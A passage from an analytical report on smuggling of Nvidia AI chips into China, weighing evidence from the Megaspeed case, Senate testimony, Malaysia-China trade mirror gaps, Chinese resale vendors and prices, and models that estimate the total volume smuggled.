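But it is weak evidence about Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, because Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent any hardware to the site. Its reporters used a public warranty database to trace the rack's serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker that is not one of Megaspeed's reported suppliers. Gigabyte's sales records could show who first bought the rack. If the buyer was Megaspeed or an affiliate, investigators would have their first direct link between Megaspeed's purchases and China.

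The rack's 72 chips are also only about 0.14% of the 50,000. The size of the loan does not help in estimating how much more hardware is there. At about $45,000 per chip, the value of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported, the rack would be worth $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the loan. The bank may have taken other collateral, or valued the rack at its price in China.

### The report of 240,000 chips

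The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* alleges that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. The figures imply about $31,000 per chip, a reasonable price for the H100s and H200s that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, made up most of the total.

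Most of these 240,000 chips cannot be the ones missing from Megaspeed. Assuming that Nvidia really did see the 86,000 chips it catalogued, only 50,000 are missing. Even if all of those went to China through her network, the other 190,000 must have come from elsewhere. The two groups together would contain between 240,000 chips, if the larger group includes all the missing ones, and 290,000, if the groups do not overlap. Even a flawless audit of Megaspeed could therefore test only about a fifth of the larger claim.

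The chip models suggest that the overlap is limited, but they do not rule out a complete overlap. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips are Blackwells, whereas most of the 240,000 were from the older Hopper generation. The rest of the 240,000 could still include 40,000 Blackwells. The mix of models also affects the computing capacity. If nearly all of the 240,000 were H100s or H200s, they would come to about 240,000 H100e. That is less than the documented total of 282,000 H100e, even though the 240,000 figure represents about 50% more chips.

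Accounts of the report also differ on whether all the chips entered China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) says that the network supplied either chips or access to their computing power, and that the account did not establish how much physically reached China. EconoTimes was summarizing a broadcast that drew on The Information and Reuters, so its wording deserves less weight than the original. If it is right, some of the 240,000 chips could be rented ones in Southeast Asia, perhaps including some of the 86,000 that Nvidia found. Those would count as remote access rather than smuggled chips.

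### What Huang told the Senate

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks later cited two of Huang's remarks from that year in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They asked for an investigation into whether the remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences, according to Reuters (2026).

Huang gave a different answer under oath on December 3, 2026. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told House members in a closed interview that some chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

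He did not extend the admission to Megaspeed. When Warren accused him of having misled the public, he denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also told Senator Chris Van Hollen that Nvidia had found no evidence for the claims during its site visits. Yet he testified that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. He may have been sincere when he made his statement that May, but Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed by the end of June.

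Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had also checked Megaspeed's affiliates. Huang replied that Nvidia was learning about the affiliates from media reports and did not yet know all of them, according to Decoding Fox News. Two months earlier, he had said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. Both statements can be true only if that count left out hardware held by affiliates that Nvidia did not know about. Huang also told Van Hollen that Nvidia had reached no conclusions about the Blackwells in China.

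Senators repeatedly pressed Huang on how many chips went to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number. He also did not say how many Nvidia chips had been diverted to China in total, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers the most important question the hearings were meant to answer. In the House interview, Huang said 138 times that he did not recall and 122 times that he did not know, according to the committees' tally reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). McGuire argues that investigators must now work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers.

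### Counting the missing chips at zero, half or all

Until they do, anyone adding up the known cases has to choose how many of the 50,000 to include, which changes the documented total considerably.

| Missing Megaspeed chips counted as smuggled | Chips in documented total | H100e in documented total | Megaspeed's share of H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | about 107,000 | about 171,000 | 0% |
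| Half (25,000) | about 132,000 | about 227,000 | about 25% |
| All (50,000) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | about 39% |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the smuggled half has the same mix of models as the whole. If smugglers had taken only Blackwells, 25,000 chips would add about 63,000 H100e instead of 56,000. Leaving out just the 17,544 GB300s, assuming they arrived after the audit, would lower the full total by about 44,000 H100e, to roughly 238,000.

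Epoch AI includes all 50,000 chips in its published list of cases, but its simulation assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 reached China. The range is better than counting all of them, which would assume that Nvidia found none in the additional warehouses and that every missing chip reached China. It is also better than leaving them out, because the only basis for that is an inventory Nvidia has not published.

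## What can trade statistics reveal about diverted chips?

Customs statistics can provide evidence of smuggling without relying on Nvidia's inventories or on prosecutors finding a case. A lawful shipment should appear in both the exporting country's records and the importing country's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 107,000 AI chips, more than twice the number missing from Megaspeed. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, but lawful trade could account for some of it.

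### How a mirror gap can expose smuggling

Economists call the difference between one country's recorded exports and its partner's recorded imports a mirror gap. The best-known study of such gaps, Fisman and Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Importers in China paid tax on what they declared, so they had a reason to declare too little. The gap was larger for products with higher tax rates, and each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion. The effect was much stronger at rates above the median of 34%, according to NBER's 2002 summary of the working paper, also titled *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*.

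The study is strong because it compares many products. The two sets of records would differ somewhat even if everyone were honest, but there is no obvious reason for honest errors to be larger for heavily taxed goods. Fisman and Wei therefore didn't need to know how much of each gap was error. This reasoning doesn't work for a gap in only one product. The server gap can similarly be compared with gaps for goods that nobody needs to hide and for countries that are not smuggling routes. If Malaysia's and China's records differ just as much for refrigerators, the server gap is much weaker evidence of smuggling.

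With AI chips, the exporter has more reason to hide a shipment than the importer does. Sending controlled servers from Malaysia to China requires a US licence and, since July 2025, a Malaysian permit. Importing the chips is not an offence in China, but lying to customs about them is. China also charges value-added tax but no tariff on most computer equipment, so an importer saves less by hiding a server than the importers Fisman and Wei studied did. OBON, the reported buyer in the Supermicro case, likewise declared its servers correctly in Thailand, where it had no reason to hide them. Smuggling should therefore make China's recorded imports from Malaysia higher than Malaysia's recorded exports to China, which matches the data.

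### Freight, timing and country of origin

Part of any mirror gap has nothing to do with diversion. Exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, while importing countries add freight and insurance. Servers are expensive for their weight, so these costs should be a small share of their value. Even at 10%, they would add only $60 million to Malaysia's $0.6 billion.

Timing can also affect the gap, because goods that leave in December may arrive in January. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a one-month delay would move roughly that much into or out of the two-year period. Freight and timing together might explain $220 million, or 7% of the gap.

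Differences in how countries identify their trading partners are harder to dismiss as a cause of mirror gaps. China attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia attributes exports to their last known destination. Suppose a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells them on to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. This creates a mirror gap even though everyone filled in the forms correctly.

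Malaysia does make servers. Supermicro began shipping from its new capacity in the southern state of Johor by the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month there, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). At $250,000 per eight-chip server, the whole gap comes to 12,800 servers. At four servers per rack, that is 3,200 racks, less than a month's output at full capacity.

The Johor factory could have made that many servers, but it could not lawfully have sent most kinds of AI server to China. Ordinary servers needed no licence, and neither did servers with H20s until April 2025. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, so the gap would disappear if a little under a fifth of them had arrived inside servers built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong. That seems unlikely, because the factory had only about four months before the restriction, and Chinese server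 makers such as Inspur could install H20s in China. The factory also cannot explain any part of the gap that arose before it opened. Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong would help test this explanation, since lawful sales through Hong Kong should appear in them.

Origin rules can also hide smuggling. If someone removes a Taiwanese-built server from a Malaysian data center and ships it to China, the importer should declare its origin as Taiwan. The server adds to the Malaysian gap only if the importer declares Malaysia instead, out of carelessness or to disguise the server's history.

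In the spring of 2025, $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China through Thailand. China's import statistics from around that time could show whether importers usually declare the last country on the route or the true origin. If they declared the last country, recorded server imports from Thailand should jump. If they declared the true origin, the jump should appear under the United States, where Supermicro assembled many of the servers.

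### From $3.2 billion to a number of chips

Converting trade value into a number of chips requires a price per chip that includes the chip's share of the cost of the rest of the server. Prices in the known cases vary enough to change the estimated number of chips by more than a factor of two.

| Price per chip | Basis for the price | Chips in $3.2 billion |
|---:|---|---:|
| $21,000 | A low price, for older chips or understated invoices | about 150,000 |
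| $25,000 | Maker's price of the H100s in the Aperia case | about 128,000 |
| $30,000 | Low end of H200 prices on American online markets | about 107,000 |
| $34,000 | Average value of Megaspeed's imports | about 94,000 |
| $50,000 | Resale price in a Chinese broker's order | about 64,000 |

The Aperia price and the broker's price come from Epoch AI's April 2026 case list. The Supermicro case in the same list works out to about $31,000 per chip, and at that price the gap would equal about 103,000 chips.

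Importers should declare the price they paid the foreign seller, which may already include a smuggler's markup. The estimate of 107,000 chips is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless importers understated their invoices to save on value-added tax. It would also be too high if the $3.2 billion gap includes ordinary servers. If a quarter of the gap were lawful trade without AI chips, the estimate at $30,000 per chip would fall to 80,000.

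The total computing power also depends on the mix of models. If all 107,000 chips were H100s or H200s, they would come to 107,000 H100e. If half were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro servers, they would come to about 187,000 H100e. The Malaysian gap would account for less than a quarter of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by all routes in those two years.

Adding the gap to the documented total could count some chips twice. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, worth about $1.7 billion, entered Malaysia, and they could make up half the gap if they all went on to China. The Supermicro servers reportedly went through Thailand and are probably not part of the gap. None of the other charged cases known to involve Malaysia is worth more than about $300 million. So if the gap is mostly smuggling, either many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China or investigators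 have missed most of the smuggling through Malaysia.

The report that Alice Huang's network moved about 240,000 chips is harder to reconcile with the trade data. Those chips were worth at least $7.5 billion, more than twice the gap. If the report is right, most of them must have taken other routes, been declared under a different description or origin, moved before 2024 or after 2025, or stayed abroad for Chinese customers to rent.

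### What a mirror gap misses

A mirror gap captures only shipments that one side declared and the other did not. In both of the 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport, the paperwork described AI servers as components. If such a shipment had reached China and the importer had declared it correctly, it would have added its full value to the gap. If the importer had repeated the false description, neither country would have recorded a server and the gap would have stayed the same. Chips in a traveller's luggage may not appear in either country's figures.

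Fisman and Wei ran into a similar problem. The gap for a product tended to be larger when closely related products had lower tax rates, which suggests that importers were passing off one kind of good as another. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and Wei found that this pattern was stronger when they measured quantities instead of values.

Researchers can look for relabelled servers in the same way. Customs services worldwide share a six-digit product classification, in which Nvidia servers fall under 8471.50 and accelerators under 8473.30, a code that also covers other computer parts. If Malaysia recorded exporting far more parts to China than China recorded importing, but far fewer servers, relabelling would be a likely explanation. Researchers can also check the average value per unit. An AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary one, so a high average suggests that AI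 servers dominate the trade.

Changes in the gap over time are also hard to interpret. If the gap narrowed after Malaysia's permit rule took effect in July 2025, smuggling might have fallen. But exporters might also have started to declare shipments they had previously hidden, or importers might have started to name a different country of origin. A narrower gap would be better evidence of less smuggling if China's recorded imports had also fallen.

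These problems also affect attempts to map where the world's chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an explorer that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. Anyone making such an estimate must choose between Malaysia's export figures, which would leave $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia, and China's import figures, which would place them in China.

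### Taiwan's exports and Singapore's invoices

A surge in shipments to Southeast Asia is much weaker evidence of diversion than a mirror gap. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than the $402 million it exported in March 2024. Tom's Hardware took the figures from Taiwan's trade administration and credited the researcher Lennart Heim with spotting them. Exports in March 2023 were worth $3.4 million, so the increase over two years was more than 55,000%. Percentages like these mostly reflect how little trade there was in the earlier month.

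The surge extended beyond March. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives $1.12 billion for January and $2.74 billion for April. Despite the headline, these figures cover a broader Taiwanese category that does not separate AI servers from laptops. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a US rule that would have limited chip exports to many countries was due to take effect in May 2025.

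A separate article from TrendForce (2025) puts Malaysia's imports from February to April at $5.33 billion, about 13% of the revenue Nvidia expected for the same quarter. Malaysia's share of Nvidia's chips must have been lower, because the import figure includes processors, memory and other parts that Nvidia did not sell.

Malaysia could also have used these machines itself. Industry estimates put the country's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about half of it serving the Chinese market, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Even if all $5.33 billion had been spent on AI servers, it would have bought about 178,000 chips at $30,000 each. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 220 megawatts, or 16% of that capacity. Capacity was probably lower in early 2025 than in November 2026, when the estimate was made, but 220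 megawatts is not implausible for a country that was building data centers so quickly.

Chinese companies make up half of the market, and import figures cannot distinguish their remote access from smuggling. A server counts the same in Malaysia's imports whether it stays in Johor to run a Chinese company's code or leaves for Shenzhen a week later. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, Teoh reports, but Malaysian rules do not require data centers to disclose their end users.

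Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is even easier to misread because it is based on where customers are billed. In the financial year ending January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, but only 1 to 2% of shipments went there. Many international companies are invoiced in Singapore and have the hardware delivered elsewhere, including to the United States.

Treating the difference as smuggling would give an implausibly high total. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so 16% of it is roughly $21 billion. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 700,000 chips, more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2024. A mirror gap is the difference between two records of the same goods crossing a border. The Singapore figures instead show where Nvidia sends its invoices and where it sends its products, and there is no reason to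 expect the two to match.

### Individual shipments

Investigators use records of individual shipments to identify sellers and buyers, because national totals do not show who they are. These records may give a product description, a value and the names of the companies involved. Some customs services release them, often through commercial databases, while others publish only totals.

The 50 shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip server. The total is about 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records.

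C4ADS counted chips only where the documents named them, and it considers its findings almost certainly an undercount. An H100 machine declared as "computer components" would be missed, so the count over-represents shippers who were careless or confident enough to name the chip. The biggest smugglers have the most to lose from an accurate description, so the counted shipments are unlikely to be typical in size.

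All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a project of the investigative group INPACT, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s through Vietnam and Malaysia. They were worth $642,060 in total, enough for about 21 chips at $30,000 each. Some of these shipments could also be among C4ADS's 50, so the two counts should not be added.

INPACT's findings show that trade records can omit important information. In one transaction, the Malaysian company named in the record appears to be a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others, and the actual supplier is unknown. INPACT also found that A100s entered Malaysia in 2024 from a company in Mumbai, and that Indian companies imported A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan. This suggests that chips invoiced in Singapore moved through Taiwan and India to Malaysia, but the records do not establish that the same chips travelled the whole way.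 One product label names a chip that does not exist. This could be a typing error, a deliberate disguise or a sign of a counterfeit, and it is impossible to tell which without the hardware.

Records like these can still prove that a route exists, since a single authentic shipment of restricted chips from Malaysia to China shows that someone could get them past the controls. As with seizures, estimating the size of the trade also requires knowing what share of it the records capture. That share depends on which countries release data and how honestly shippers describe their goods. The 0.4% figure cannot serve as the share, because C4ADS's shipments also came from India and Vietnam, and the Malaysian gap may include lawful trade.

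### Purchases by Chinese institutions

Procurement records cover the Chinese end of the route. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese contracts cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, well below the $50,000 per chip in the broker's order, possibly because some of the chips were old. Sellers often included the chips in large orders covering many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals.

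Only one of the four examples that C4ADS published shows a completed award for a named AI chip that the United States restricts. It is a contract under which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards, but that document is a tender for a contract not yet awarded, so it shows only what the university hoped to buy. A contract from a Peking University medical center lists Nvidia networking equipment, and one from Minzu University lists a facial recognition server without naming its chip.

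Even that purchase does not prove recent smuggling. A reseller might have stocked four A100s before the controls began or bought them from a previous owner, and a contract shows only when the chips were sold, not when they were imported. An H100 would be stronger evidence, because the controls came into force as that model was reaching the market, so very few could have entered China legally.

Procurement records are also a poor guide to the size of the trade. Public universities and institutes have to advertise many of their purchases, but private technology companies, the buyers most likely to want thousands of chips, do not. A search of public contracts could therefore miss almost all of the computing power used to train China's leading models.

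### Malaysia's own check

Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13, 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had since left the country and, if so, whether lawfully. Six days later, a deputy minister told parliament about the review, which customs and enforcement agencies will assist (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

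The ministry may not have a complete list of chips to start from. In early 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), but Malaysia still does not require a licence to import them. Export records also omit any server that a smuggler hid from Malaysian customs. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, but if officials looked only at export declarations, they would have missed any chips that were smuggled out.

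The declarations behind China's $3.8 billion of recorded imports would be far more useful. They should identify the Chinese importers and describe the goods, which could help investigators trace the sellers. But China's customs service holds the declarations, and it has little reason to help the United States enforce its export controls.

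## What does the resale market inside China show?

Almost anyone can find the shops and brokers that sell smuggled chips in China, though few outsiders can see the country's customs declarations. Reporters counted 70 to 100 of these sellers in 2024, and the *Financial Times* documented at least $1 billion of sales in about three months of 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates from such reports that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of that to more than five times as much, mainly because nobody knows how much the largest vendors sell.

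### Why vendors are easy to find

Chinese law lets people trade the chips as long as they pay their taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Vendors have advertised everything from gaming cards to complete B200 servers on the Chinese social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu. GamersNexus met middlemen, users and repair shops for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), and concluded that in China the trade is "just a market".

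People in the trade are more guarded about their suppliers and volumes. Those who spoke to Reuters for *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) withheld their names to avoid attention from US or Chinese authorities. Reporters can therefore count vendors much more easily than they can count chips.

### What reporters found

In July 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they said were Nvidia's restricted chips. Buyers could usually get them within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Epoch AI notes that the *Journal* contacted 25 of the distributors and that many sellers handled dozens of chips a month. If all 70 sold three dozen a month, the total would be about 30,000 chips a year.

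A month later, the *New York Times* article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu) reported larger deals. The reporters identified nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another business owner, who showed the reporters photos and a message to his supplier, described a $103 million shipment of servers from Hong Kong to mainland China with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or about $51,000 per chip. It would take about 55 vendors, each selling three dozen chips a month, to sell that many in a month.

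The chips were probably real. Swanson said in Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024) that experts thought such advanced products would be very difficult to counterfeit on this scale, though some could be refurbished older chips.

The *Financial Times* investigation of July 2025 is stronger evidence of volume because it drew on sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews. It found that at least $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of this. Reuters could not verify the $1 billion finding (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55% were B200s.

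These chips may largely be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. Several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, around when $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly reached China. B200 servers sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States, so that batch could have fetched about $765 million, or three-quarters of the $1 billion. The *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products, according to Epoch AI, but it also mentioned Dell and Asus, and nobody has established how many of the chips are the same.

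### From vendor counts to 140,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist give four reasons to believe that smuggling is extensive. The first is that Chinese buyers have long obtained American technology despite export controls. The second is that Chinese developers strongly prefer American chips. Only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. These two reasons make smuggling likely but don't show how large it is. The third is press reporting, including a Chinese start-up founder's estimate that the country had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024.

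For the fourth, Grunewald and Fist searched two Chinese shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao, and the forum Baidu Tieba for H100s and H200s, then checked the results by hand. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to all 132 listings gives

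57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which is the source of the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024.

That figure is hard to believe as a count of chips in stock. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth almost $3 billion, and they would equal about 70% of the chips that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers brought in that year. Many sellers were probably advertising chips they could order, like the vendor who told the *Times* he could have them delivered in two weeks. Grunewald and Fist call the stock data patchy and likely unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

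Their estimate of 140,000 comes from a separate model. Its main part is a multiplication:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12.

The authors used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 for the number of vendors, roughly half to double the 70 or so that the *Journal* and their own searches had found. For monthly sales, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor. The low figure matches the average in the news reports they collected, about 200 chips per vendor per year, and the high figure reflects the larger orders that some vendors described as regular. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips per vendor per month, give 117,000 chips a year.

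The other part of the model covers smugglers who set up real cloud companies in third countries as fronts. The authors assumed there were one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The simulation's median was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval that Epoch AI reports as 17,000 to 772,000. The median in computing capacity was lower, about 103,000 H100e, because roughly a third of the chips in the model were A100s.

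In October 2023, the same authors had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their new median was 11 times that number, largely because reporters had since found much bigger deals.

The 20% chance for cloud fronts now looks low, since Company-1, the alleged front in the Supermicro case, was already buying on a large scale by mid-2024. But raising the percentage could count some chips twice, because any that end up with a vendor in Shenzhen are already included in that vendor's sales.

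### How a few large vendors dominate the total

The model's result depends far more on sales per vendor than on the number of vendors.

| Vendors | Chips per vendor per month | Chips per year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 38 | 130 | about 59,000 |
| 75 | 130 | 117,000 |
| 150 | 130 | 234,000 |
| 75 | 17 | about 15,000 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 900,000 |

The total increases fourfold from the lowest to the highest number of vendors, but almost 60-fold from the lowest to the highest sales. Even a perfect census of Chinese chip vendors would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

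Average sales are so uncertain because vendors differ enormously in size. Suppose that 70 of the 75 vendors sell 17 chips a month each and the other five sell 1,000 each. Together they sell about 74,000 chips a year, 81% of them from the five large vendors. A reporter who found all the small vendors but none of the large ones would estimate about 14,000. If ten of the 75 vendors were large instead of five, the total would nearly double to about 133,000, close to the published median.

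Gate of the Era's $400 million in sales over three months would amount to between 6,500 and 7,600 B200 chips, at $420,000 to $490,000 per eight-chip server. That is more than 2,000 chips a month, about as many as 130 vendors at the bottom of the model's range would sell. The model's upper figure of 1,000 is for the average vendor, so one larger seller does not contradict it. Gate of the Era also made these sales during an unusual rush, so its monthly average over a full year may have been much lower.

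Press reports don't reliably show how many such vendors exist. Reporters are more likely to hear about large deals and report them, which would make the average too high. But the biggest smugglers may not advertise, which would make it too low. Epoch AI later reused the vendor model but gave each vendor its own sales figure, so a few could be much larger than the rest.

### Duplicate sellers and hidden buyers

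Some vendors have nothing to sell, and others run several storefronts. If only the 25 distributors the *Journal* contacted were real, and each sold 130 chips a month, they would sell 39,000 a year in total.

Another problem is that vendors resell chips to each other. An importer might sell 1,000 chips to a wholesaler, who sells them to a shop, which sells them to a start-up. If all three sellers report their sales honestly, a researcher who adds up the sales will count 3,000 chips. Several brokers can also advertise the same batch before any of them has bought it.

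Buyers who arrange their own imports would make the estimate too low, because nobody would need to advertise their chips in China. In one case that Grunewald and Fist describe, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect them. Nvidia did require an inspection because the order was so large, according to Epoch AI. Some weeks later, the chips went to the buyer in China.

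Large buyers have good reason to buy from suppliers further up the chain, with whom they can negotiate lower prices and more reliable delivery. They may also hide their role. Industry sources told Reuters that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of US sanctions (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). The visible market therefore probably over-represents small customers, such as the universities and institutes whose 56 chips C4ADS found in procurement records.

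Repair shops provide a rough check that does not depend on vendors' sales figures. Around a dozen Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips in mid-2025, mainly H100s, according to BNN Bloomberg. One could repair up to 500 a month and another up to 200, or 8,400 a year together. Industry sources said a chip usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If the two shops were working at full capacity, their repairs would correspond to 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use.

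Some of those chips were A100s that China had imported lawfully before the controls, and the shops may have had spare capacity. But about ten other companies also did repairs, and most of China's H100s were still too new to need them. The check suggests that China had at least tens of thousands of restricted chips, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 100,000 from 300,000.

### What prices add

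Prices are easier to observe than sales. If smugglers bring in enough chips to meet demand, competition between vendors should keep the premium over the maker's price low, but if chips are scarce, buyers will bid it up. In the cases that Grunewald and Fist collected, mostly from 2023 and 2024, the median price was 1.3 times the maker's price, so vendors could evidently find supplies easily enough.

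Prices rose sharply in 2026. The table compares reported prices for an eight-chip B300 server with the US price of around $550,000 given by The Next Web (2026).

| Date | Reported price in China | Multiple of US price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($570,000) | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 |
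| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |

The June price comes from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The November prices come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The $2.8 million product that Downing calls a "rack" is almost certainly an eight-chip server, because a full rack of 72 chips would cost more than that even at the maker's price.

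The multiples depend on the US price used. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts that price at around $400,000, which would raise the June multiple from 2.0 to almost 2.8. Ferreira's highest price is an asking price, so buyers may have paid less.

Industry sources attributed the increase in April to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. By June, Chinese customs had also frozen imports of chips that the United States had approved for sale. In November, Nvidia's 49% limit on its cloud partners' Chinese business probably led some Chinese customers to look for servers in China.

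Prices alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose Chinese buyers spend $100 million a month on servers that cost $1 million each, so they buy 100. If the price doubles and they still spend $100 million, they buy 50, and smuggling has halved. But if they spend $200 million, they still buy 100, and smuggling has not fallen.

Prices for old chips suggest that the shortage was widespread. Servers with A100s, a five-year-old model, roughly tripled in price between late 2025 and June 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for old hardware if they could easily get newer chips.

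Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The high prices of late 2026 are consistent with smuggling being small relative to demand then, but they are not evidence that it was small in 2024 and 2025, when premiums were much lower.

High prices also give smugglers more reason to take risks. In mid-2025, a seller could make more than $100,000 on a B200 server. Someone who buys a B300 server for $550,000 and sells it for $3.4 million makes $2.85 million before paying for transport, false papers and middlemen. A crackdown that raises prices this much may attract new smugglers. Ferreira found B300 servers still openly on sale in late November.

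The price increase also means that a given dollar total represents fewer chips. At mid-2025 prices, $1 billion would have bought about 17,600 B200s, but at the highest price reported in November 2026, it would buy about 2,400 B300s.

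## How do researchers get from known cases to a total?

The documented cases come to about 282,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025 is 660,000. Epoch scaled up the known cases to allow for undetected ones, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, and separately estimated sales by vendors inside China, which gave about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty in scaling up the cases is the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that prosecutors or journalists have found. Nobody has measured that rate for AI chips.

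### The 2023 forecast

The earliest estimates were based on almost no known cases. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that the number of controlled chips reaching China that year was in the hundreds. They forecast that smugglers could bring in about 5,500 in 2025 if people linked to China attempted large-scale smuggling and nobody took new countermeasures. Their 95% interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%.

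The forecast drew on two scenarios for 2025: about 1,500 chips from small orders by many shell companies, and about 14,000 from bulk orders by a few cloud companies acting as fronts.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times what Grunewald and Aird forecast and above the top of their forecast interval. If that median is right, they assigned at most a 2.5% chance to a number that high.

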